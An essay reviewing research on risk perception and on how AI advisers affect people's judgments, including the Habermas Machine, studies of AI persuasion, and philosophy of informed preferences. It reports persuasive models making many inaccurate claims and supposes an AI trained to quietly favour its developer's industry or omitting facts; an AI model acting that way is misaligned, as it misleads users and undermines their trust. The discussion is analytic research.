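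Neither adjustment would put hazardous waste sites above radon in the EPA's comparison of environmental problems, but this doesn't prove the public ranked the two wrongly. The adjustments are based on what people would pay to reduce their own risk, and someone may object to a company poisoning a stranger's well but not be willing to pay more for their own safety. Adding a percentage to the value of preventing each death also can't represent the view that the company should clean up its waste even if the money would save more lives elsewhere.

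American guidance lets analysts consider such concerns without putting a price on them. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget to withdraw the 2023 version of Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing regulations, and reinstate the 2003 version. The 2003 circular tells agencies to express benefits and costs in money where they can, and to describe the important ones that they can't. It also recommends a threshold analysis, which calculates how much the unpriced benefits would have to be worth for the regulation to justify its cost.

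Suppose a cleanup costs $60 million a year and prevents five deaths a year, each valued at $10 million. The measured benefits are $50 million a year, so the cleanup is worth doing only if people value the added control and fairness at $10 million a year or more. Analysts can calculate that figure, and officials and residents can then argue openly about whether control and fairness are worth that much.

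## How does AI assistance change what people conclude?

An AI adviser could change people's conclusions about a hazard by giving them a risk estimate that differs from the one they would have reached alone. It could also persuade them through the conversation, whatever the estimate. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately. Some ask AI models to judge risks, and others measure people's opinions before and after they use an AI system.

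### AI models' estimates of risk

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. An earlier survey asked 1,321 AI researchers the same question.

| | AI models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 10.2% | 16.2% |
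| Median estimate | 10.0% | 5% |
| Range of the middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

Estimates from models released since March 2026 were even closer together than those from older models, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.4 percentage points rather than 5.5. The newer models' estimates weren't higher on average.

Someone who asked several models could think there was a consensus on this question. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls of experts. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources. Repetition may not fully explain the estimates, because more expensive models gave higher ones, though price is only a rough guide to how capable a model is. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million tokens (small pieces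 of text) to 13.2% for those priced at $16.

If many people consult these models, their answers could cluster around 10% while the experts remain divided. Two friends who asked different models might take their agreement as confirmation that 10% is right.

Models have rated cybersecurity risk lower than people have. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) invented a company that answered 18 questions about its security, mostly favourably. For example, it said that its staff manually updated an inventory of about 85% of its software. Five models and 50 people rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the people's averaged 3.60.

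The human raters were IT and security professionals, so this was not a comparison with the public. The 32 senior or expert professionals gave higher risk ratings than the others (an average of 3.87 versus 3.12), the reverse of the usual pattern in which experts see less risk. ChatGPT averaged 2.92, close to the less senior group's 3.12, while the other four models averaged between 1.50 and 1.87.

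Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but nobody can check the ratings against the real risk because the company is fictional. The models and the people tended to give higher risk ratings to the same answers (a correlation of 0.81). As with Slovic's scales, two raters who expect the same harm may choose different numbers. The two groups may also have disagreed about the facts, if the experienced professionals suspected the company of exaggerating and the models rated its answers as if they were true.

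The gap was much smaller when researchers asked for probabilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), language models simulating experts estimated probabilities for a risk model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Their estimates were within 6% of human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Models have done less well at assessing product safety. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI* describes research in which safety experts found significant limitations in ChatGPT's assessments.

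### Do models have attitudes to risk?

An adviser with accurate probabilities may still recommend too much or too little caution. Two doctors can agree that a patient is in moderate danger, yet only one may order immediate treatment. Psychologists call this a difference in risk attitude, and it resembles the disagreements that the value reading describes.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) asked six models and 100 people to judge how dangerous a situation was and then choose what to do. The tasks were flying a drone, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. Five of the models kept nearly the same order, from most to least cautious, in every task. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. The models differed from each other less than the people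 did.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, argue that much of what looks like a model's character comes from how researchers test it. They gave 56 models personality and risk questionnaires and tasks involving risky choices. A good personality questionnaire includes opposing statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second.

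Suppose people answer on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). If *F* is their average answer to the worrying statements and *R* their average answer to the calm ones, then

anxiety = 3 + (*F* − *R*) ÷ 2

tendency to agree = (*F* + *R*) ÷ 2 − 3

Someone who averages 4 on the worrying statements and 2 on the calm ones scores 4 for anxiety and 0 for the tendency to agree. Someone who averages 4 on both scores 3 for anxiety, the middle of the scale, and 1 for the tendency to agree. A questionnaire with only worrying statements would give these two people the same anxiety score.

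The tendency to favour one end of the scale accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between individuals among about 21,000 people. Five models gave the same number for every statement. The ten proprietary models, the most capable in the study, were less biased than the others but more biased than the average person. Most of the others were fairly small, so the result may exaggerate the problem for the systems people usually consult.

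The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In Sun and colleagues' tasks, models became more cautious as they judged the danger to be greater, so their choices depended on the situation and not just on a preference for certain numbers. But a model that also favoured one end of the scale would look consistently bold or cautious if the bold choices were always at the same end. To rule this out, researchers would have to reverse the order of the choices in some trials and check that each model's apparent attitude to risk stayed the same.

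No study seems to have asked language models to rate the 30 hazards from *Rating the Risks*, so we don't know whether their ratings would be closer to those of the experts or the League of Women Voters. The closest work is probably *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024). It used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, to predict how people rate 1,004 risks. The predictions were about as accurate as those from the psychometric paradigm. This shows that ordinary language contains a lot of information about what people fear, but it doesn't show how a model would rate the hazards itself. A model asked about the original 30 might also repeat published results from its training data.

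### What could change in a person's mind?

Experiments on AI advice usually measure whether people's opinions change. It is harder to tell why they change, as a simple example shows. Suppose a resident of the town that might take radioactive waste judges the proposal like this:

verdict = benefit − *w* × danger

Here *w* is the weight the resident gives to danger. If the benefit is 8, the danger 6 and the weight 2, the verdict is 8 − 12 = −4, and the resident opposes the site. After talking to an AI adviser, the resident's verdict is +2.

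The adviser may have convinced the resident that a leak is less likely, lowering the resident's estimate of the danger from 6 to 3 (8 − 2 × 3 = 2). Or the resident may still rate the danger at 6 but now give it a weight of only 1 (8 − 1 × 6 = 2). The first change is about facts and the second is about values, but a survey that measured only support for the site would record the same result for both. It also wouldn't distinguish either from a resident who changed neither judgment and said yes because the adviser sounded confident.

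Researchers can separate these explanations by asking participants about the danger and its importance as well as their verdict, or by controlling what the AI system can supply. The experiments below mostly use the second method.

### The Habermas Machine

Much of the recent work on AI and group discussion refers back to the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. The machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people would reach agreement if they deliberated rationally under ideal conditions.

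About five people privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings, much as in an election, to choose which statements to show the group. The participants rank those statements and criticise the winner, and the system writes a new set for them to rank. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

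In a comparison with trained human mediators, participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer on average, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. People can prefer a statement without changing their minds, however, so the researchers also measured how divided each group was before and after the discussions:

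group agreement = share on the larger side − share on the smaller side

Group agreement is measured as the majority's share minus the minority's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 percentage points (60 − 40), and if one person joins the majority, the score rises to 60 (80 − 20). Agreement rose after people used the machine, but not when they exchanged opinions without a mediator.

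New facts from the AI system probably don't explain this convergence. Its task was to combine what participants had written, and the design deliberately left aside the quality of the information, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. Participants could have learned facts from each other, but so could the people who exchanged opinions directly, and they didn't converge. So the way the system combined participants' opinions seems to have mattered.

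The machine may have shown people a compromise they hadn't thought of, or a moral argument in a form they could accept. It may also have shown them what most of the group thought, and some may have gone along with it. Support for the majority's position did grow, but the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight, which should have made it less obvious which view the majority held. The researchers found no relationship between bias in the statements and changes in people's opinions, so there is little sign that the machine's bias steered people.

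The researchers asked participants whether and how the process had affected their views, but such answers can be unreliable. The design also can't show whether participants found the arguments persuasive or wanted to agree with the group.

### What followed the Habermas Machine?

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. This is a serious problem for disputes about risk, because both panels in the poor town might agree that any waste site should be safe and any payment fair, and still disagree about whether to accept the proposed site.

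Tessler and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in large groups, where a system that seeks approval might produce short, bland statements. For a group of 1,000 residents, they suggest finding common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could check at each stage whether their objections were still in the statements. They also suggest that AI could give participants trustworthy information, although this would make it harder to tell whether the facts or the mediation had changed people's minds.

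*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, so that they don't have to keep reading and writing as the discussion develops. A group's conclusion could then change even if none of its members changed their minds.

Other researchers have used AI to prepare people for group discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three conditions. Everyone read the same neutral summary of a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. For the next seven minutes, some talked to an AI system that asked questions about their views, some wrote answers to similar questions alone, and some watched an unrelated video. They then discussed the policy in groups of three.

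The AI system had instructions to stay neutral. It had no web access and was supposed to tell people who asked for facts to look them up themselves. It asked people to separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and to consider how an opponent might reason.

Groups that had used the AI system had better discussions, as measured by criteria such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected opposing arguments. The effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.31 compared with the video and 0.27 compared with writing alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen group from the AI condition would do better than one from the video condition about 59% of the time. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed about the policy.

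The language model that scored the discussions had also acted as the reflection partner, so it might have favoured people who had picked up its way of arguing. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and had people check a sample of 108 messages, and found the scores consistent.

When people changed their opinions is more relevant here. People who used the AI system changed theirs after reflecting, before talking to anyone else, while people in the other two conditions changed theirs after the group discussion. If the system followed its instructions, facts it supplied did not cause these earlier changes.

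Li and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests one explanation. People tend to overestimate how well they understand a policy, and their views become less extreme when researchers ask them to explain step by step how it would work. They learn no new facts about the policy, but they realize they know less than they thought. The AI system's questions may also have made people think about values they had neglected. The choice of questions could also have steered them, as a choice of facts can. The experiment makes it unlikely that facts from the AI system changed people's minds, but it doesn't distinguish between these other explanations.

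Who has to make the opposing argument also seems to matter. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared political conversations in which people defended their own side with ones in which they had to argue against it. When people defended their own side and the AI system presented the other, their opinions became less polarised immediately, with an advantage of 0.20 in Cohen's *d*. The benefits of arguing against their own side appeared later, so an experiment that measured opinions only at the end of the conversation would have missed them. Because the AI system could use both facts and moral arguments for the opposing side, the comparison doesn't show which moved people.

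### Conversations designed to persuade

The largest of these experiments tested AI systems set up to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of 76,977 British adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, which lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

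The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Two other strategies did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

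A month after the conversations, 36% to 42% of the change that GPT-4o had produced in the first study remained. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Giving the models personal information about the participants added less than half a point to the effect on average, so this personalization was not the main reason the conversations were persuasive.

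The amount of information mattered much more. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. This doesn't show that people changed their minds because they learned facts, since many of the claims were false. The researchers used an AI model to assess more than 466,000 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. They had compared the model's judgments with those of professional fact-checkers. The most persuasive conditions tended to be less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when its instructions stressed information, compared with 78% when they didn't.

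The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change in opinion, people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

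On these figures, a person heard about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation (5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9) and between six and seven in the most persuasive kind (22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6).

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion also didn't increase with the number of inaccurate claims once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The models may have become less accurate simply because they made so many claims.

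This evidence suggests that information changes people's minds more effectively than moral appeals, but it doesn't show that people learned anything. They may have believed the claims, in which case some changed their minds because of false ones. Or they may have forgotten most of the details and been impressed that the other side had so much to say. The experiment randomised the strategy, so we can be fairly confident that instructions to use facts made the models more persuasive. But such instructions can also change a model's tone and confidence, and opinion ratings don't show which claims people believed.

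The poor results for moral reframing are weaker evidence about values than they seem, because the models may have been bad at reframing. Facts can also change which values people apply. For example, someone who learns that a policy mainly harms the poor may begin to judge it by its fairness instead of its cost.

Developers can change how persuasive a model is without making it larger. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points when compared directly, and the more persuasive version's claims were 12.5 percentage points less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a system to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o's. Assisted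 conclusions may therefore depend on which version of a model people used.

All the persuading models were told to defend a position the researchers chose, and participants were paid to take a survey. An adviser that tries to present both sides might have a smaller effect, and people who aren't being paid may be less willing to spend nine minutes discussing politics with an AI. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller with current systems.

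After the conversation, researchers could tell participants which of the AI system's claims were false. If participants' opinions then moved back towards where they began, this would suggest that they had relied on those claims. If their opinions stayed the same, they might have had other reasons for changing their minds, or they might not want to admit that the AI system had misled them. Researchers could ask participants how likely and how important they thought each consequence of the policy was, before the conversation and again after the correction, which would help to distinguish these possibilities.

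## Is a better-informed conclusion more likely to be correct?

Anyone who thinks AI-assisted conclusions are right because the people who reached them were better informed is relying on an argument like this:

1. People with the AI adviser know more of the relevant facts.
2. The two groups don't differ in any other way that matters.
3. So the difference in knowledge explains why they disagree.
4. So the people with the adviser are right.

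The risk debate mainly casts doubt on the assumption that the groups differ only in how much they know. EPA's specialists knew more about radon than the poll respondents, but the two groups were also counting different things. The assumption that the advised group knows more is usually safer, though the Cumbrian farmers knew more about sheep than the scientists who advised them.

Randomly assigning people to use the adviser or not helps only partly. The two groups will have similar values on average at the start, but the adviser may change how much its users care about consent, or lead them to think only about deaths. By the end, the groups may differ in values as well as knowledge.

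The last step also works only if the adviser selects facts fairly, because a true fact can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose a proposed plant would cause 14 deaths, six from accidents and eight from later illness. People without an adviser guess nine. An adviser correctly reports the six accidental deaths but leaves out the deaths from illness. Its users have learned something true, but they lower their estimate to six, which is further from the correct total.

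The inference that a better-informed conclusion is more likely to be correct works best when both groups want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. Sunstein describes Slovic's finding that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. They presumably value their houses as much in dry years as in wet ones, so a change in values probably doesn't explain the difference. Telling them how often the river floods would probably help them decide better. The inference is also safe when one option is better in every respect anyone cares about, since people's priorities then make no difference.

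### Ten deaths or six?

An invented example shows how the inference from "better informed" to "more likely to be correct" can succeed or fail with the same facts. A town has to choose between two ways to generate electricity. Option A would kill 10 workers who accepted the risk when they took the job. Option B would kill six residents who never agreed to any risk. People without an adviser wrongly believe that B would kill nine, and they choose A. Since they think A would kill more people, they must count an imposed death as worse than an accepted one. An AI adviser corrects the estimate for B to six, counts all deaths equally, and recommends B.

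Let *w* be the weight that people give to an imposed death, where an accepted death counts as 1. Then

harm of A = 10

harm of B = *w* × number of deaths from B

| Weight on an imposed death | Harm of B if it kills nine (the mistake) | Harm of B if it kills six (the truth) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, so choose B | 6, so choose B |
| 1.5 | 13.5, so choose A | 9, so choose B |
| 2 | 18, so choose A | 12, so choose A |

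If people in the first town give imposed deaths a weight of 1.5, B is better by their own values (9 against 10). The adviser is right, and they chose A only because they had the number wrong. If people in the second town give imposed deaths a weight of 2, A is still better (10 against 12), so their conclusion was right by their own values despite their mistake. The answer changes at a weight of 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.67. Under Sunstein's rule that governments should respond to values and not to blunders, the government should choose B for the first town and A for the second.

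The adviser counts all deaths alike, so it would have recommended B even with the mistaken figure (9 against 10). Its better information therefore doesn't explain its recommendation. An observer who saw that the adviser had a more accurate number and a different conclusion would naturally but wrongly assume that the number had led to the conclusion.

The example doesn't show that a weight of 2 is correct. Someone who thinks every death matters equally can say the second town is making a moral mistake, and they may be right. But the adviser's knowledge of how many people B would kill isn't evidence that the town is making one.

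The adviser could have avoided the problem by also asking residents how many deaths among people who accepted the risk would be as bad as six among people who didn't. Residents who answer "nine" should choose B, and those who answer "twelve" should choose A. Many people would probably give a range, such as nine to twelve, and then the corrected figure doesn't settle the choice.

### What would a fully informed person want?

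Some philosophers think that what is good for people depends on what they would want if they knew the facts. In an article on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it contains water, when it contains bleach. Satisfying that desire would not be good for them.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive criticism by the available facts and logic. In the process he called "cognitive psychotherapy", a person would vividly go over the relevant information. This reflection was supposed to be free of value judgments, so that any change in desire would come from the facts rather than from praise, blame or encouragement. An AI adviser that told people which option a decent person would choose would not meet this condition.

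In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. "Lonnie-Plus", who has complete information and reasons perfectly, would see that clear liquids would help. On Railton's account, something is good for a person if their fully informed self would want them to seek it.

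Railton asked what a person's informed self would want *for the actual person*, because the two have different needs. As crazy88 and a co-author point out, someone going to the cinema has a reason to check what time the film starts, but their fully informed self would already know.

This gives us a reason to trust informed preferences about our own lives, but the town's choice is harder. Railton was explaining what is good for a particular person, which he distinguished from what is morally right. A fully informed worker might want option B and a fully informed resident option A, each to avoid being killed. The town could know both preferences and still not know how to divide the danger between them.

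### Why should information give a preference more authority?

The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks our desires determine what is good for us should want to correct those desires. We replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch could never be wrong. Similarly, Enoch argues, it makes sense to correct our desires only if something is good for us independently of them.

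Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information shows people what an option would really be like. Testers who carefully study which ice cream someone likes best might have the person clean their palate before each flavour, so that they react to the ice cream and not to a lingering taste such as toothpaste. The testers can have this reason without thinking that one flavour is objectively the best.

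Sobel's reply suggests a way to judge changes of mind after talking to an AI adviser. If a resident switches to B after learning that it would kill six people rather than nine, they are responding to a more accurate picture of B. If they switch because the adviser was friendly or kept raising the subject, they are reacting to the adviser, as the ice cream taster might be reacting to the toothpaste.

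### Objections to the fully informed self

Sobel was defending the use of information in general. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he had argued that it is unworkable to define a person's good as what they would want if they were fully informed. According to crazy88's summary, one problem is that a person's informed selves at different ages might give conflicting advice, and it is unclear which to follow.

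A deeper problem is that people may have to live some lives to know what they are like, and living one may make it impossible to judge another fairly. Sobel considers an informed self who lives every possible life in turn, forgets each one before starting the next, and finally remembers them all. But someone who suddenly remembers a thousand lives may see each of them very differently from how it felt at the time, and might be driven mad. Sobel also worries that a perfectly informed self would decide that we, with our limited lives, would be better off dead.

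The philosopher Connie Rosati made related objections in 1995. In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) describes someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of not noticing their feelings. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would need two incompatible personalities, and might have no personality left with which to prefer either life.

Rosati also asked why people should care what their informed selves want. If someone hates chocolate, the wishes of an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of them give them no reason to order chocolate pie. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) similarly describes a labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That love is weak evidence of what would make the labourer's own life go well.

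These objections apply to waste sites too. An adviser can tell residents how much radiation a leak would expose them to, but it can't so easily tell them what it is like to raise children for 20 years beside a site that frightens them. The residents themselves may not know until they have done it. Perhaps they would stop noticing the site after a few months. Either way, an adviser that gave only the dose would leave out something that matters to the choice.

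Several replies drop the requirement of *full* information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't apply to accounts that require only what a person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends preferences based on accurate information and careful judgment, without requiring complete information or unlimited intelligence. How much people need to know can then depend on the choice they face. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the blogger gwern, suggests that Sobel's argument relies on the informed self never making a mistake, yet we take advice from doctors who are sometimes wrong.

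So the objections are much stronger against the idea that a fully informed self defines what is good for us than against the idea that better information usually helps. A resident can benefit from learning that B would kill six people without having lived a thousand lives.

But Shemmer identifies a difficulty that remains even if full information is possible. Suppose your informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and wants you to convert too. It might be unreasonable for you to follow this advice, because someone with the same information could reasonably have decided not to convert. The weight given to imposed deaths may be similar. Residents who learn the true figure must stop believing that B would kill nine people, but the figure doesn't settle whether an imposed death should count once or twice. Two equally well-informed people could therefore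 choose differently without either needing correction.

### Simulating an informed public

Political scientists have tried to calculate what the public would want if it knew more. Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who defines people's interests as the preferences they would have with perfect information, including what they would learn by living with the results of each choice. No survey can measure that, so researchers use a much simpler test of knowledge.

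As Econlib (2008) explains, the researchers quiz people on political facts, such as how many senators each state has, then ask for their views on policy and record characteristics such as income, sex, race and party. They can then compare people with similar backgrounds but different quiz scores, and predict what everyone would think if they had scored as well as the best informed.

The following invented figures show how this works for a town of 1,000 people considering a waste site.

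| Group | Number with low scores | Their support | Number with high scores | Their support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 450 | 20% | 150 | 40% |
| Homeowners | 100 | 50% | 300 | 60% |

At present 380 people support the site (90 + 60 + 50 + 180), or 38% of the town. To simulate an informed town, the researchers give all 600 renters the 40% support found among well-informed renters, and all 400 homeowners the 60% found among well-informed homeowners. That makes 480 supporters, or 48%. Polling only the high scorers would have given 53%, because two thirds of them are homeowners, compared with 40% of the town. The simulation corrects for this difference. Real studies apply the same reasoning using statistical models with many more characteristics.

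The political scientist Larry Bartels applied this method to American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. In *The Irrational Electorate*, published in The Wilson Quarterly, he reports that people's actual choices were about halfway between the ones they would have made if fully informed and coin tosses. He found that shortcuts, such as relying on a candidate's party, did not enable uninformed voters to vote as if they were informed, and that their mistakes did not cancel out across the electorate, as some political scientists had hoped. Other analyses have found that poorly informed voters in established democracies vote much like well-informed ones, so the size of the effect is disputed.

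Althaus applied the method to opinions about policy and found that the public's lack of knowledge can distort poll results. Knowledge is also spread unevenly across social groups. On some issues the public seemed more progressive than it would be if informed, and on others more conservative.

The method has the same weakness as the inference about AI. It assumes that once researchers control for income, party and so on, knowledge is the only important difference between people with high and low scores. But people who follow politics closely may also have different priorities, which census categories don't record. In the invented town, the well-informed renters might support the site because they understand the risk of a leak. Or they might be the renters who expect to move away soon and have had time to read about the site because they don't have children. In that case, teaching the other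 renters about leaks would not make them agree.

Better-informed Americans were much more likely to dislike the tax cut that the US government introduced in 2001. Bartels inferred that information would have turned more of the public against the cut. That follows only if information caused the difference in opinion between informed and uninformed people. Similarly, the finding that people who knew about nanotechnology liked it more does not show that their knowledge was the reason.

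Robert Erikson, another political scientist, wasn't convinced by Althaus's simulations. Econlib quotes him as observing that on economic issues the simulated electorate is more favourable to free markets and more opposed to government services. Those may be the views people would reach if they knew more economics, or they may be views common among the kind of people who do well in political quizzes.

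Quiz scores can also depend on people's values. Kuehn (2010) criticised a related test that measured economic "enlightenment" by whether people gave the answers its designers considered correct, arguing that an answer may reflect several things besides knowledge. Someone who dislikes regulation might agree that a certain regulation raises prices without knowing anything about it, and so be scored as enlightened. More questions, or clearer ones, would not fix this unless researchers could tell why people gave their answers.

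Even an accurate quiz may test the wrong facts. Knowing the number of senators is probably a sign that someone follows politics, but it doesn't help anyone judge a waste site. A simulation can therefore suggest that people's opinions depend on what they know, but it is much weaker evidence of which opinion they would hold if they knew the relevant facts.

### How AI advisers differ from experts

Three differences make the inference harder to defend for AI advisers than it was for experts. The first is that an AI adviser can argue with its users as well as inform them. It can keep answering objections until a user has no more to raise, so the user may change their mind because of the arguing rather than the facts, as may have happened in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

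An AI adviser may also serve the interests of the company that made it. Differences between toxicologists in industry and in universities suggest that experts have this problem too, but anyone can ask where a toxicologist works. If a developer trained its AI to slightly favor the developer's own industry, a user asking about a power station would be unlikely to notice.

The third difference is that one adviser can give millions of people the same omission. Suppose 1,000 residents each estimate how many people B would kill, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of four deaths. Some guess too high and others too low, so much of the error disappears from the average:

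typical error of the average = 4 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.13 deaths

Now suppose they all consult the same adviser, which leaves out four deaths. Their average will be four too low, however many people ask. The residents' agreement would look like strong evidence, but it would be one opinion repeated 1,000 times. Even without a shared adviser, real people's errors aren't fully independent, since people read the same newspapers. Asking several AI models may not help much, because models can give similar answers even where experts are divided, as they did in Kauk's study.

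An AI adviser is better placed than the experts were in other ways. It can ask each user how much they care about consent and apply that weight to the correct figures, whereas the EPA's specialists couldn't interview everyone in the country. A comment on crazy88's article describes a more ambitious version, in which an AI system learns how a person makes decisions, replaces their beliefs with more accurate ones, and works out what they would then choose. This would handle the case of the glass of bleach, because the person wants water and is mistaken only about what is in the glass.

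The commenter warns that an accurate model of how people decide would be very messy. People may not have a fixed weight for imposed deaths until someone asks, and the wording of the question could affect their answer. Fumagalli discusses an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that allows for this. Under it, one option is better for a person only if they never choose the other when both are available. If their choice depends on something irrelevant, such as how someone presents the options, the approach does not rank the options unless the person has demonstrably made a mistake. An adviser could use this idea by describing the deaths first to some residents and the lack of consent first to others. If the order changes their choice, neither answer is good evidence of what they value.

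Researchers could also compare the same person with and without an AI adviser, which nobody could do with a toxicologist and a member of the public. They could ask a resident to estimate the deaths, give imposed deaths a weight, and choose between A and B. They could ask again after supplying only the corrected figure, and a third time after the adviser has argued for B. A resident with a weight of 1.5 should switch to B on seeing the figure, while one with a weight of 2 should stay with A. If the second resident switches only after hearing the arguments, and now gives imposed deaths a weight of 1, the corrected figure can't explain the switch.

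The comparison is imperfect because people can't forget what they have learned, and they may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Similarly, Railton noted in 1986 that giving someone the information needed to find out what they would want may alter their wants in other ways. Asking about consent at the start may also make people care about it more. Researchers could check for this by giving some people the figure alone and others the figure with the arguments, and asking each group only once.

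### When reflection changes people's values

The example has so far treated the residents' weights as fixed, but people sometimes change their values for good reasons, and an adviser that prompts such a change hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Suppose a resident gives imposed deaths a weight of 2 because the workers in option A accepted their risk. The adviser asks whether it would matter if the power station were the only large employer in town. The resident, who had not thought about this, decides that the workers' consent means less than it seemed to and lowers the weight to 1.2. The harm of B is now 7.2 (6 × 1.2), so the resident chooses B.

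The new conclusion may well be better than the old one, even though the number of deaths has not changed, because the resident noticed a fact about jobs and thought harder about what counts as consent. Someone who defends the unassisted conclusion as an expression of values would have to explain why the resident's original weighting deserves more respect than the revised one.

Railton thought that people's wants often improve through experience. If Lonnie, who is ill abroad, happens to drink a lot of 7-Up and feels better, Lonnie may come to want clear liquids in that situation without learning about dehydration. Railton also warned that a culture can teach people wants that conflict with their interests, so a change is not always an improvement. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends informed preferences against Rosati by arguing that a person's ideals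 are part of what motivates them. Someone who would like to be fairer can therefore welcome a change that makes them fairer, even if fairness doesn't yet motivate them very strongly.

Some signs help us tell whether a change of mind is an improvement, though the fact that it followed reflection isn't enough. People who changed their minds for a reason should be able to explain that reason in their own words, and should usually still accept it a month later. Shemmer suggests that a person's informed self should give only advice the person could in principle reasonably accept, which requires that someone the person has good reason to trust could see the justification for it. That seems a fair requirement for an AI adviser too, although an easily understood justification can still be wrong.

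Researchers could also randomly assign each resident one of two advisers, one that argues for giving imposed deaths more weight and one that argues for giving them less. If nearly all the residents end up at about the same weight, the arguments for that weight are probably stronger, unless the two advisers share a bias. If the advisers move their groups equally far in opposite directions, the residents' new values depend mostly on which adviser they were assigned.
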